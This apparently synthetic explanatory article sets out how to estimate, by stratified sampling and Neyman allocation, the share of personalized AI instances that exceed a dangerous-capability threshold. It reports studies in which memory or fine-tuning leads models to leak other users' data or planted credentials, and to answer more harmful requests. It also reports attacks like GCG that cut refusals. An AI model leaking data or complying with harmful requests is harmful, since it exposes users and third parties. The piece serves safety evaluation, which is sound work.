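# Stratified sampling and optimal allocation for testing personalized AI instances by usage intensity, domain and tenant size

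## Personalized AI instances, exceedance and stratified sampling

Stratified sampling is a method for estimating a property of a large population by dividing it into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Survey statisticians have used it for about a century on households, crops and businesses. It also suits the many slightly different copies of one AI model that are created when the model retains information about its users, or when customers train it on their own data. Some of these copies may have dangerous capabilities that others lack, and a developer can examine only a few thoroughly. The problem is to estimate, with a fixed number of tests, what share of all the copies exceeds a capability threshold.

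An instance is the shared base model plus the memory, adapter or fine-tuned weights of one user or customer. The fleet is all instances of one deployment on a stated date. A tenant is a customer organization whose users and data stay separate from those of other customers.

### How one model becomes many

A chatbot with memory stores facts about its user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. The model's weights are the same for every user, but its input differs. ChatGPT gained "saved memories" in April 2024, which it mostly wrote when a user asked it to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also used past chats to build a picture of the user without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 version that revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. A remembered fact can be stored in several places,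 so OpenAI tells users who want to erase one to check the memory summary, saved memories, old chats, stored files and connected apps. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) says that engineers who run such services now manage a shared model plus per-user state.

A company that wants a model fitted to its own documents may go further and change the weights. A full retrained copy for every customer is expensive to store and serve, so providers often freeze the base model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside it. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which expresses the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. In Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026), a system for training and serving LoRA adapters, the most compact adapters are less than 1% of the size of the base model, and the developers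 built a catalogue of 1,000,000 adapter revisions. This shows how many revisions the system can hold, not how many customers it has, since adapters in MinT can also be experimental versions or rollback points. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) describes services that host thousands of tenant-specific adapters at once.

One commercial example is Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which trains "tenant-specific LLMs" on an organization's data and opened first to a limited set of customers. According to Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026), a Microsoft customer can also switch on reinforcement learning (training by reward) so that its tuned model keeps learning from feedback about its own actions. Two tenants' models that started with identical weights would then diverge through use alone.

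Some kinds of customization don't add instances. Cursor, a coding tool, trained its model on live use and aimed for a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours, but all users shared the result. Such a fleet changes often without becoming more varied. Mistral's *Forge* lets enterprises train models from the pre-training stage onward, but a model built from scratch shares no base with the others, so it falls outside the definition. OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining eligible customers on January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model, so instances with the same base will leave the fleet together.

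### Why a developer cannot test every instance

A full capability test runs a model through a long series of tasks to score a skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Running it once on the base model does not measure what memory or further training has added. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that stored memory can shape behavior long after the original conversation.

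Running the full test on every instance is infeasible for the largest services. OpenAI designed its memory system for hundreds of millions of users. If, for illustration, a full test took one machine-hour, a single pass through 100 million instances would occupy more than 11,000 machines for a year, and the background process would rewrite many of the memories under test long before the pass finished. Smaller fleets have the same problem on a smaller scale. *MinT* built its own catalogue of a million adapters and still audited only 256 entries, spread over all 100 of the catalogue's shards (segments).

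### Exceedance, frame and weight

Exceedance means that an instance scores above a capability threshold fixed in advance. The tester records x = 1 if it does and x = 0 otherwise. The share of the fleet that exceeds the threshold, p, is the average of x across the fleet.

Each outcome x is recorded as 0 or 1, so x² equals x, and both have an average of p. The variance is the average of x² minus the square of the average of x, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). The standard deviation is the square root of that. It is 0.045 in a group where 0.2% of instances exceed and 0.49 where 40% do, close to the maximum of 0.5, which occurs when half exceed. A group in which almost no instances exceed is nearly uniform, so the developer can roughly predict the next few results from a handful of tests. A mixed group needs many more tests for an equally precise estimate.

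To draw a sample, the developer needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the instances that could be selected. According to Statistics Canada's *Methodology of the Canadian Labour Force Survey*, the frame should match the target population as closely as practical constraints allow. For a fleet, that match depends on the frame's date as well as its completeness, because users join, leave and accumulate memory every day. Hidiroglou (2025), in *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada*, similarly notes that the population of firms changes so much that the frame needs continual updating. Each test result also needs to be tied to a fixed version of the instance. MinT does this by freezing each exported adapter as a numbered revision and attaching every reported score to the revision that produced it. A memory-based instance would need a comparable snapshot, preferably a copy, so that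 the test does not write new memories into a user's account.

The draw must also be a probability sample, which Statistics Canada defines as one where every unit has a known and positive chance of selection. Knowing that chance lets the tester scale up from the sample to the fleet. The sampling weight of a tested instance is the number of fleet instances it stands for, which equals one divided by its chance of selection. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* gives the example of a school with 100 students, 25 of whom answer a questionnaire. Each respondent has a weight of 4, so if 10 of the 25 applied to science programs, the estimate for the school is 40. In a stratified sample, the weight is the size of the stratum divided by the number of tests in it, and instances from different strata usually have different weights.

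### An invented fleet of 100,000 instances

The table below shows an invented fleet with invented exceedance rates. The rates are based on the assumption that exceedance becomes more common with heavy technical use, and a real fleet might show a weaker or different pattern. The fifth column gives the expected number of tests in each stratum if the developer drew 1,000 instances at random from the whole fleet, and the last column gives the expected number of exceedances found in those tests.

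| Stratum | Instances | Share that exceeds | Instances that exceed | Expected tests out of 1,000 | Expected exceedances found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light use | 70,000 | 0.2% | 140 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B: moderate use, general domains | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 200 | 2.0 |
| C: moderate use, technical domains | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | 60 | 3.0 |
| D: heavy technical use, small tenants | 3,000 | 15% | 450 | 30 | 4.5 |
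| E: heavy technical use, large tenants | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Whole fleet | 100,000 | 1.49% | 1,490 | 1,000 | 14.9 |

The developer does not know the third and fourth columns. The aim is to estimate the 1.49%.

The simplest design is simple random sampling, in which every possible set of 1,000 instances has the same chance of selection. The estimate is the share of tested instances that exceed. Its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth over repeated draws, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of tests. This gives √(0.0149 × 0.9851 / 1,000), or 0.38 percentage points. Because the fleet is finite, the exact formula also multiplies by √(1 − 1,000/100,000), but this factor is 0.995 and doesn't change the rounded result. The range within two standard errors of the truth is about 0.7% to 2.3%, or 700 to 2,300 dangerous instances in a fleet of this size.

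The exceedance rate p is hard to estimate precisely when exceedances are rare. For small p, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of exceedances in n tests. Fifteen exceedances give a relative error of about 26%, regardless of how many tests it took to find them. Reducing this to 10% by simple random sampling would take about 6,200 tests.

Most of those tests would go where there is little to learn. About 900 of the original 1,000 fall in strata A and B and yield between three and four exceedances, while the other 100 yield eleven or twelve. Stratum E has the highest rate, 40%, but receives only about 10 tests on average, too few to estimate that rate with a standard error below about 15 percentage points. Chance could easily put as few as 4 or as many as 16 instances from E into the sample, a difference of nearly 5 expected exceedances, or a third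 of the expected total. The developer could have prevented that part of the error, since the usage records show each instance's stratum before testing begins.

Stratified sampling fixes the number of tests in each stratum beforehand, so the mix of strata in the sample does not vary by chance. The developer can also test some strata more heavily than others and correct for the imbalance by weighting the results. The standard allocation rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests in each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it.

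How much this helps depends on how concentrated the exceedances are. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, calculated the gain for a trait found in 5% of a population, using two strata and comparing Neyman allocation with proportional allocation, under which each stratum's share of the tests equals its share of the population. Suppose 20% of the people in one stratum have the trait. If that stratum covers 5% of the population, it contains only a fifth of everyone with the trait, and Neyman allocation lowers the variance by only 4%. If it covers 20% of the population, it contains four fifths of them, and the variance falls by 32%. A high rate in one stratum therefore helps little unless that stratum also contains much of the rare group. In the invented fleet, strata D and E make up 4% of the instances and 57% of the exceedances, so uneven testing should help. But A and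 B together contain 340 instances above the threshold, and a developer who skipped them would miss nearly a quarter of the total.

### Two simplifying assumptions

The calculations assume that each test gives the right answer. In practice, a capable instance may fail through bad luck or weak prompting, and an estimate of the share that *scores* above the threshold will then differ from the share that is capable, however the strata are chosen.

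They also assume separate adaptation, meaning that one customer's data changes only that customer's instance. Some designs violate this assumption. *Pin Once, Swap Light* criticizes a method of compressing adapters into a common set of components because each new user's data modifies the shared part and so silently shifts the model for all existing users. This does not affect the standard error for a fleet frozen at one date, since the randomness comes from selecting the sample and not from the instances. But if a single update can push many instances over the threshold together, an estimate may be out of date within hours, and retesting a few instances will not show which others have changed.

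### Origins, and the lack of a direct precedent

The theory goes back to the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. In the 1920s statisticians disagreed over whether to draw samples at random or to choose them deliberately so that they resembled the whole. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani chose deliberately when they sampled Italy's 1921 census. They kept 29 of the 214 districts, selected so that their averages matched the country's on seven characteristics, but the match on other characteristics was often poor. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, objected that the accuracy of such a sample rests on assumptions that nobody can check without a much larger survey, whereas random sampling within strata gives a computable error "whatever the unknown properties of the population". A developer who tests a few customers that seem typical relies on the same kind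 of assumption.

Neyman also showed how to divide a fixed number of draws among strata. Tchuprow had derived the same rule in 1923, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, but his paper came to light only after Neyman's. Neyman advised on a survey of the structure of the Polish working class that was close in scale to the invented fleet. It grouped 123,383 small districts, each with about 250 people, into 113 strata and sampled 1,621 of the districts (1.3%). Neyman preferred many small units to a few large ones, because people in the same district tend to be alike and a sample of a few big districts can be misleading. By the same reasoning, a developer with 1,000 tests would probably do better to draw instances one by one than to test every user of a few tenants.

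Two searches, the second confined to preprints posted since June 2025, found no published case of a developer applying these methods to a fleet of personalized instances. Unpublished work inside companies could exist, and the second search would have missed anything that appeared only on a company's website. The closest published studies sample other units. *ReLE* (2026) samples benchmark questions put to one model at a time. It divides them into strata by type of ability, tries 5% of the questions in each, and uses Neyman's rule to decide how many more to run. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) samples test cases to estimate how often a code model fails, and compares several stratified designs with other designs. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) is closer in that it forms some of its strata from deployment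 records such as the model version, but it samples individual predictions. The formulas hold for any population that can be listed and divided, including instances. The savings these studies report do not necessarily carry over, because savings depend on how much exceedance differs between strata, and nobody has published that for a real fleet.

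## Choosing usage intensity, domain and tenant size as strata

A variable is a good basis for strata if exceedance rates differ between the groups it creates and the developer knows its value for every instance before testing starts. The developer knows the month each account opened, but that month may be unrelated to exceedance. Whether an instance's memory contains working exploit code might predict exceedance well, but the developer would have to search every memory to find out.

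The value of differing rates can be calculated. Let W_h be stratum h's share of the fleet and p_h its exceedance rate. The variance of x across the whole fleet then splits into two sums:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²

The first sum is the average variance within the strata, and the second measures how far the stratum rates lie from the fleet's rate. Under proportional allocation, only the first sum adds to the sampling error, because the design fixes how many tests each stratum gets. In the invented fleet of 100,000 instances, the total variance of 0.01468 splits into 0.01245 within strata and 0.00223 between them. Stratifying therefore removes 15% of the variance, and 1,000 stratified tests are about as precise as 1,180 tests drawn at random from the whole fleet. If all five strata had the same rate, the second sum would be zero and stratifying would not reduce the variance.

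Stratifying by a badly chosen variable wastes effort but does not bias the estimate, as long as the draws within each stratum are random and the stratum sizes are correct. A developer can therefore try stratifying by usage intensity, domain and tenant size even though there is little evidence that these variables help.

Most of the relevant experiments measure unsafe behavior, such as leaking a password or answering a harmful request. They don't measure dangerous capability, which is what a model could do if it didn't refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) shows that behavior can change without capability changing. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which can bring refusals close to 0% without lowering scores on a benchmark such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

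The relevance of the behavioral evidence to exceedance depends on how the tester treats refusals. If a refusal counts as a failed task, weaker safeguards raise the score and can push an instance over the threshold without any new skill. If the tester removes refusals before testing, only skill affects the score, and most of the evidence on memory and fine-tuning is much less relevant.

### Usage intensity

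Usage intensity is a candidate stratum because a heavily used instance has stored more and may have moved further from the base model. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied whether ordinary, harmless use makes agents with memory less safe. They first showed how such a study can mistake the effect of riskier tasks for an effect of memory. An email agent accumulated violations as it worked through one Enron employee's mailbox, 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, but so did an agent with no memory. Enron was heading for collapse, and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. A developer who compared light and heavy users by their live conversations would have the same problem, since heavy users may ask for riskier things.

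The researchers solved this by keeping the requests fixed and varying only the memory. They replayed the first part of a stream of interactions to build up the agent's memory, froze it, and then gave the agent the same 40 requests. They repeated this after every 200 interactions. They also gave each request to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if an AI judge flagged the answer given with memory, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from something the agent had retrieved. In one of their examples, an assistant at a medical practice answers a question from one diabetic patient with another patient's records.

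The researchers used two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar, along with Enron mailboxes. They compared eight memory architectures, which differ in what they store and how they search it. Violation rates usually rose as the history grew, by an amount that depended on the architecture. Designs that search widely through old material, including MemTree, Self-Controlled Memory, Generative Agents and a long-term store ranked by similarity, reached about 0.3–0.5 on the synthetic streams. Short-term memory, which returns only the latest items, stayed flat, often at 0.1–0.2. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at 0.05–0.15, but the architectures ranked in the same order. Most of the upward trend remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the content of the memory mattered more than its sequence.

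These rates do not measure how often such violations happen in deployment, because the main set of requests came from cases where at least one architecture had already failed in a trial run. A random set of harmless requests gave the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge also flagged too many violations. In 855 pairs of answers that a human checked, it attributed 161 violations to memory, of which the human confirmed 81, and it missed none. Based on the kinds of error they saw, Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the whole curve evenly and cannot create the trend. But one kind, mistaking a user's own data for someone else's, could plausibly become more common as a memory fills up.

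A second experiment, which needed no judge, used OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms on which an agent works inside the user's computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. The researchers planted unique strings as fake credentials and checked whether the agent exposed them in its answers, files or logs. Before each of 20 software tasks, they filled the memory with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated routine work. The violation rate rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 0.10 (2 of the 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (6 tasks) on SecLaw.

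This is the most direct evidence that the volume of memory matters, though the filler's content may also have contributed. The filler included routine talk of configurations and services, which the researchers think makes handling credentials seem normal.

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless memories make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, has ten personas, each with a history of ordinary conversations, and 750 harmful queries in eight categories, such as financial crime and self-harm. The researchers ran five memory systems on five models and compared each with the same model without memory. An automatic detector classified answers as harmful or not and agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled responses. The table gives the average share of queries that drew a harmful answer.

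| Model | No memory | With memory (lowest to highest of five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The average rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without memory. These models are old now, but the consistency of the increase suggests a simple first split between instances with memory on and those with it off.

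PS-Bench gives weaker support for dividing the instances with memory by how much they have stored. With GPT-4o-mini and the memory system LDAgent, the harmful share rose from 25.1% when the system retrieved one memory per query to 31.2% when it retrieved ten. With another system, MemOS, it rose from 26.4% to 31.9%. But the number of memories retrieved per query is a system setting and would normally be the same for light and heavy users, who differ in how many stored memories the system can pick from.

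Neither study reports how much scores vary across instances, and the share of instances that exceed a threshold depends on that spread as well as on the average. Suppose scores in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the averages are 20 and 25. If the threshold is 35, 0.13% of the lower group and 2.3% of the higher group exceed it, a 17-fold difference. If the threshold is 60, almost no instances in either group exceed it. A modest effect of memory on average scores could therefore make usage intensity an excellent stratifier or a useless one, depending on the spread and the threshold.

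The memory architecture may matter as much as the volume, judging by the gap between short-term memory and the wide-searching designs. The model matters too. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored from 0 to 100 how far assistants brought up a user's sensitive history without being asked. All four models scored near zero without memory. With memory, GPT-5.4-mini scored 8.9–26.6, depending on how it received the history, while the other three scored 51.3–83.0. Instances in one fleet usually share a base model and a memory system, so neither can usually define the strata. During the rollout of a new version, however, old and new run side by side, and the developer should put them in different strata before dividing either by usage.

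### Messages, tokens or stored memory

The choice of usage measure changes which customers count as heavy users. In May 2026, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reported that companies at the 95th percentile of usage generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical companies. The number of messages explained only 36% of that gap, and most of the gap came from richer and more complex work per message. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the heavy users sent 16 times as many messages per worker as typical companies.

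A later edition, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, compares the top 10% of companies with those between the 45th and 55th percentiles, using output tokens per active user. The gap grew from 2.6-fold in January 2026 to 8.3-fold in June, which suggests that a boundary drawn in January could be badly out of date by June. The 8.3 is not comparable with the earlier 3.5 because the definitions differ. Codex produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens among enterprise customers in June. A token count therefore largely reflects agent work, and a few long tasks can move a user into the heaviest group.

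Industries also rank differently depending on the measure. Manufacturing came first in intensity of ChatGPT use but ranked low for use through the API, the interface on which companies build their own software. Growth rates differ too, although the figures cover different products. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Report Shows Soaring Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports a 30% annual rise in weekly ChatGPT messages per worker and a 320-fold rise in API reasoning tokens per organization.

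| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | How often the user writes | A greeting counts as much as a request for a day's work |
| Output tokens | How much text the model produces | Agent tasks dominate, and they may leave little in memory |
| Sessions | How many separate occasions the user returns | Ignores the length and difficulty of each session |
| Stored memory | How much later answers can draw on | Nearly equal for all active users once a fixed-size memory fills up |

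For an instance with memory, the amount stored seems the best measure of usage intensity because it is closest to what Al-Tawaha and colleagues varied. Unlike a lifetime message count, it can also fall when a user deletes memories. Output tokens would be a reasonable second choice if the memory system keeps only a fixed amount.

For an instance with its own adapter, none of the four may matter, because chatting does not change the weights unless the adapter keeps learning from use. The amount of training is a better candidate. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models for up to five passes through the data. The models became more harmful than their base versions, and further passes either raised the harmfulness score again or left it unchanged.

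All of these are counts, which leave out what the memory contains. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built monitors that use what the agent has retrieved to predict a violation before it writes an answer. Monitors that used only metadata, such as similarity scores and the age of each item, did worse than one that compared the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved memories. The monitors predicted violations in single answers, not exceedance, but the result is a reason to expect limited help from usage counts alone and to look at subject matter as well.

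### Domain

Domain could affect exceedance if adapting a model to a subject makes it more skilled in that subject or less likely to refuse requests about it. The first possibility is more natural for capability testing, but there is little direct evidence for it. To find the worst that gpt-oss could do, OpenAI trained it in dangerous subjects, using web browsing for biology and hacking exercises for cybersecurity. An ordinary customer's training data are unlikely to resemble that. A limited search found no experiment on whether a memory full of laboratory notes or security reports raises a model's score in that subject.

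There is more evidence on refusals. Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations to some users' histories, each set built around a theme such as depression, disease or money trouble. Harmful answers became more common mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or became rarer elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the match between memory and request, not the amount of memory, drives the effect. This seems to conflict with their finding that retrieving more memories raises the rate of harmful answers, but both could be true if retrieving more memories makes it more likely that one matches the request.

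If this result carries over to fleets, the domains worth using as strata depend on the test. For a test of hacking skill, the developer should separate software and security work from everything else, while separating lawyers from doctors would probably add little. For a biology test, the important group would be life science.

The same study found large differences between individual users. On its harder set of queries, written to fit each persona, one combination of model and memory system gave harmful answers to 40.8% of Deborah's queries and 15.9% of Evan's. Deborah has lost people close to her and leans on the assistant emotionally, while Evan's conversations are mostly routine. Deborah's queries also drew more harmful answers without memory (15.8% against 6.6%), so memory added about 25 percentage points for her and 9 for Evan. Usage counts and a domain label such as "personal life"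 might not separate these two users.

Domain looks weakest as a stratifier for fine-tuned models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the known problem that models often refuse less after training on harmless data from one field, using medical, legal and financial versions of older open models. The medical version of Llama-2-7B-chat complied with none of 100 harmful prompts asked normally. It complied with 18.4% when an attacker manipulated how the model generates text and left out its usual chat format, and with 31% under the automated attack GCG. The measured weakness thus depends heavily on the severity of the test, so a stratifier may matter under a severe test even if it looks useless under a mild one.

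The subject of the fine-tuning data may have little effect on how much safety a model loses. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a safer way to fine-tune, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data with standard LoRA as a baseline. Training on medical questions did no more damage than training on a broad mix of instructions. The model refused 62–67% of harmful requests after the medical training and 60.5–65.5% after the broad training, depending on the benchmark.

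Fraser and colleagues point to a different cause. They trained their models on two general collections of questions and answers, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. When they trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness stayed much lower. Training on new material therefore seems to raise harmfulness, whatever the subject. A developer might learn more by recording whether an instance has been fine-tuned, and on how much data, than by recording its field.

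They also found variation that no choice of strata can remove. Five models were trained on the same data with the same settings and differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. In the most extreme case, one run could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another 0.82, though some of that range came from randomness in the answers. Two customers with identical records could therefore still fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and only testing would show this.

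Domain is also harder to know in advance than usage. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,764 organizations with ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and used an automatic classifier to sort messages by task. The classifier's records begin only on October 30, 2025, and suitable task data were available for 973 of the organizations. A developer with similar gaps should keep the unclassified instances in their own stratum, because leaving them out would limit the tested population to instances with good records.

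The customer's industry is a poor substitute for what the instance does. Chatterji and colleagues found that industries differ in which tasks people try at least once. Financial and tax tasks, for example, are much more common in finance and insurance. But most messages in every industry are for the same few activities: documentation, technical digital work and communication. Departments are becoming less informative too. OpenAI reports that between February and the summer of 2026, weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments and 5-fold in engineering, and that coding made up almost 60% of agent messages in design. An instance that belongs to a lawyer or a designer may now be doing technical work, so the developer should classify instances by what they do, not by who owns them.

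### Tenant size

Tenant size is the easiest of the three variables to obtain, because the developer bills by it, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because it can stand for the number of seats, use per seat, or the degree of customization.

The meaning of a tenant's seat count depends on what counts as an instance. If each employee has a personal memory, a tenant with 10,000 seats contributes up to 10,000 instances, and the tenant's size alone does not make any of them more heavily used. If all employees share one adapter, the tenant contributes a single instance. When a fleet has both kinds of instance, testers should separate them before sorting by size.

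Chatterji and colleagues found that larger companies are more likely to adopt AI but use it less per employee. This finding comes from a sample of US public companies, separate from the 1,764 organizations in their study of job titles. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter 424. Among adopters, larger companies had fewer messages, active users and output tokens per employee. The researchers report no such drop in messages per active user, so the difference may come mainly from employees who don't use the tool at all and therefore have little or no memory to test. Among people who do use it, company size may predict very little about intensity. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) also reports that the gap between heavy-using and typical companies appears across company sizes.

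Customization is probably the best reason to expect size to matter. A large company can more easily afford its own fine-tuning and may connect the model to more internal tools. But the developer can already see from its records whether a tenant has an adapter and which tools it has connected, and these measure customization more directly than size does. Customization also varies with usage. OpenAI reports that 19% of weekly users in the companies with the heaviest use work with skills, which are reusable instructions for agents, compared with 3% in typical companies. For plugins, which can connect an agent to company data and tools, the figures are 21% and 9%.

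None of this work links tenant size to exceedance, or even to unsafe behavior. The invented fleet has a higher rate at large tenants than at small ones, but that is an assumption. Size may still be worth recording for other purposes, such as reporting results to large customers.

### What it costs to leave a variable out

A developer who ignores a variable that matters gets a less precise estimate. In the invented fleet, leaving out tenant size merges strata D and E into one with a rate of 21%, and leaving out domain among moderate users merges B and C. The table shows how much each merger raises the variance of the estimate from 1,000 tests.

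| Strata merged | Variable ignored | Proportional allocation | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E (15% and 40%) | Tenant size | +4% | +2% |
| B and C (1% and 5%) | Domain | +0.6% | +7% |

Under proportional allocation, the merger with the larger gap in rates loses more precision. The order reverses under Neyman allocation, which allocates more tests where the standard deviation is high. The standard deviations of D and E are fairly close (0.36 and 0.49), so both strata need heavy testing and merging them loses little precision. The standard deviation of C is more than twice that of B (0.22 against 0.10), so a merged stratum would test B too heavily and C too lightly. For a developer who plans to allocate tests unevenly, the most valuable variable is one that separates instances with almost no chance of exceedance from those with a small but real chance, while separating risky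 instances from very risky ones helps less.

This favors stratifying first by whether an instance has memory or an adapter, then by how much it has stored, then by whether its work matches the capability under test. Tenant size comes last, and the developer can drop it if there are too many strata. The number grows quickly. Four usage bands, five domains and three tenant sizes make 60 strata, which leaves fewer than 17 tests for each on average.

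## Setting stratum boundaries and the number of strata

Domains are already categories, but usage intensity and tenant size are numbers, so the developer has to choose cutoffs, such as the one between light and heavy use. Both are usually very skewed, with most instances having stored little and a few having stored a great deal.

### The cumulative-square-root rule

In 1950 Tore Dalenius derived equations for the best boundaries on a numerical variable, but they were hard to solve because the boundaries depend on one another. Later that decade Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published an approximation that needs only a frequency table. Patricia Gunning and Jane Horgan noted in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2004) that it was still often used.

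The developer sorts the instances into many narrow bins of equal width and takes the square root of the count in each bin. The developer then adds up the roots from the lowest bin to the highest and divides the running total into equal parts. The table applies this method to an invented distribution of stored memory across 100,000 instances.

| Stored memory (thousand tokens) | Instances | Square root | Running total | Band |
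|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 52,900 | 230 | 230 | Light |
| 2–4 | 19,600 | 140 | 370 | Moderate |
| 4–6 | 10,000 | 100 | 470 | Moderate |
| 6–8 | 6,400 | 80 | 550 | Moderate |
| 8–10 | 4,225 | 65 | 615 | Heavy |
| 10–12 | 2,500 | 50 | 665 | Heavy |
| 12–14 | 2,025 | 45 | 710 | Heavy |
| 14–16 | 1,225 | 35 | 745 | Heavy |
| 16–18 | 900 | 30 | 775 | Heavy |
| 18–20 | 225 | 15 | 790 | Heavy |

The roots add up to 790, so the ideal cuts for three bands are at 263 and 527. The nearest bin edges have running totals of 230 and 550, which puts the boundaries at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The bands contain 52,900, 36,000 and 11,100 instances.

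The rule works because counts are roughly even within a narrow band. The band's size is its density (instances per token) times its width, and its standard deviation is proportional to its width. Size times standard deviation is therefore proportional to density times width squared. This is the square of the band's share of the running total. Under Neyman allocation, the sampling error depends on the sum of these products across bands, and for a fixed running total that sum is smallest when the shares are equal.

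The result depends on the number of starting bins, and there is no theory for choosing that number, according to R Documentation's *strata.rule*. Very skewed data make this problem worse. Baillargeon and Rivest (2011), in *The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification*, applied the rule to the real-estate values of 284 Swedish municipalities, using 50 bins and five strata. Three very large municipalities stretched the scale so far that most bins were empty, and the top stratum covered 43 of the 50. The design needed a sample of 41 to estimate the average value with a standard error of 5%. When they first set the three municipalities aside to be sampled with certainty, a sample of 19 was enough.

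A few instances with enormous memories would stretch a token scale in the same way. The developer can set them aside, or use wider bins at the top and scale up their roots, doubling the root for a bin four times as wide. The US Census Bureau's *Strata Boundary Determination* points out that the Dalenius–Hodges method assumes a continuous distribution. A large group of instances with empty memories, all at exactly zero, violates that assumption. The simplest remedy is to give them their own stratum.

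Gunning and Horgan proposed a simpler rule for skewed variables, in which each boundary is a fixed multiple of the one before. With values from 5 to 50,000 and four strata, the boundaries are 50, 500 and 5,000. The rule doesn't work if the smallest value is zero.

### Setting boundaries and sample size together

Under the cumulative-root rule, the sample size is chosen after the boundaries are set. Lavallée and Hidiroglou (1988), in *On the stratification of skewed populations*, instead search for the boundaries that need the smallest sample to reach a stated precision. Their design always has a take-all stratum at the top, in which every unit is sampled, and several "take-some" strata below it.

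The user fixes the number of strata L and a target coefficient of variation c, which is the standard error divided by the quantity being estimated. Values between 1% and 10% are usual. For any set of boundaries, the required sample is

n = N_L + [Σ W_h² S_h² / a_h] / [c² X̄² + Σ W_h S_h² / N]

where N is the population size, N_L the number of units in the take-all stratum and X̄ the average size of a unit. The sums run over the take-some strata. For each of these, W_h is its share of the population, S_h the standard deviation of size within it, and a_h its share of the sample left over after the take-all units. The algorithm starts from provisional boundaries, calculates n, adjusts the boundaries to reduce n, and repeats until they settle.

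Lowering the top boundary adds units to the take-all stratum, but it removes the largest and most variable units from the strata below, which then need fewer draws. In the Swedish example, the design with a sample of 41 took 10 of the 15 municipalities in its top stratum and 31 of the others. Taking all 15 reduced the 31 to 9, for a total of 24.

Requiring a take-all stratum can increase the sample size. Baillargeon and Rivest found that removing the requirement reduced the sample from 92 to 82 for a list of debtors to an Irish firm. They also found that the original algorithm can stop at a poor solution. On a population of US cities, it gave a sample of 137, while a random search found a design with 114. The random search shifts one boundary at a time and keeps the change if the sample size falls.

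A developer usually has a fixed number of tests rather than a target precision. The method can also set boundaries for a fixed number of tests, and Hidiroglou proves that the two versions give the same boundaries when their sample sizes match.

### Business surveys as a model

Business surveys are probably the closest working model for a fleet. In the design Hidiroglou describes, the statistician first divides firms by industry and region, then divides each of these primary strata by size, calculating boundaries separately for each. In a fleet, domain would replace industry, and stored memory or tenant size would replace enterprise size. Region has no obvious counterpart, though model version could fill that role during a rollout. Separate boundaries make sense for a fleet too, because a memory that is large for a legal assistant may be small for a coding agent.

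Hidiroglou's worked example uses simulated sales for 43,173 establishments, divided by five provinces and three retail industries into 15 primary strata. A coefficient of variation of 1% for the national total required a sample of 2,452 establishments. Each primary stratum had to reach a coefficient of about 2.9% on its own, which meant sampling a larger share of the small strata. The sample included 90 of Manitoba's 336 building-supply dealers, but only 201 of Ontario's 9,980 food stores.

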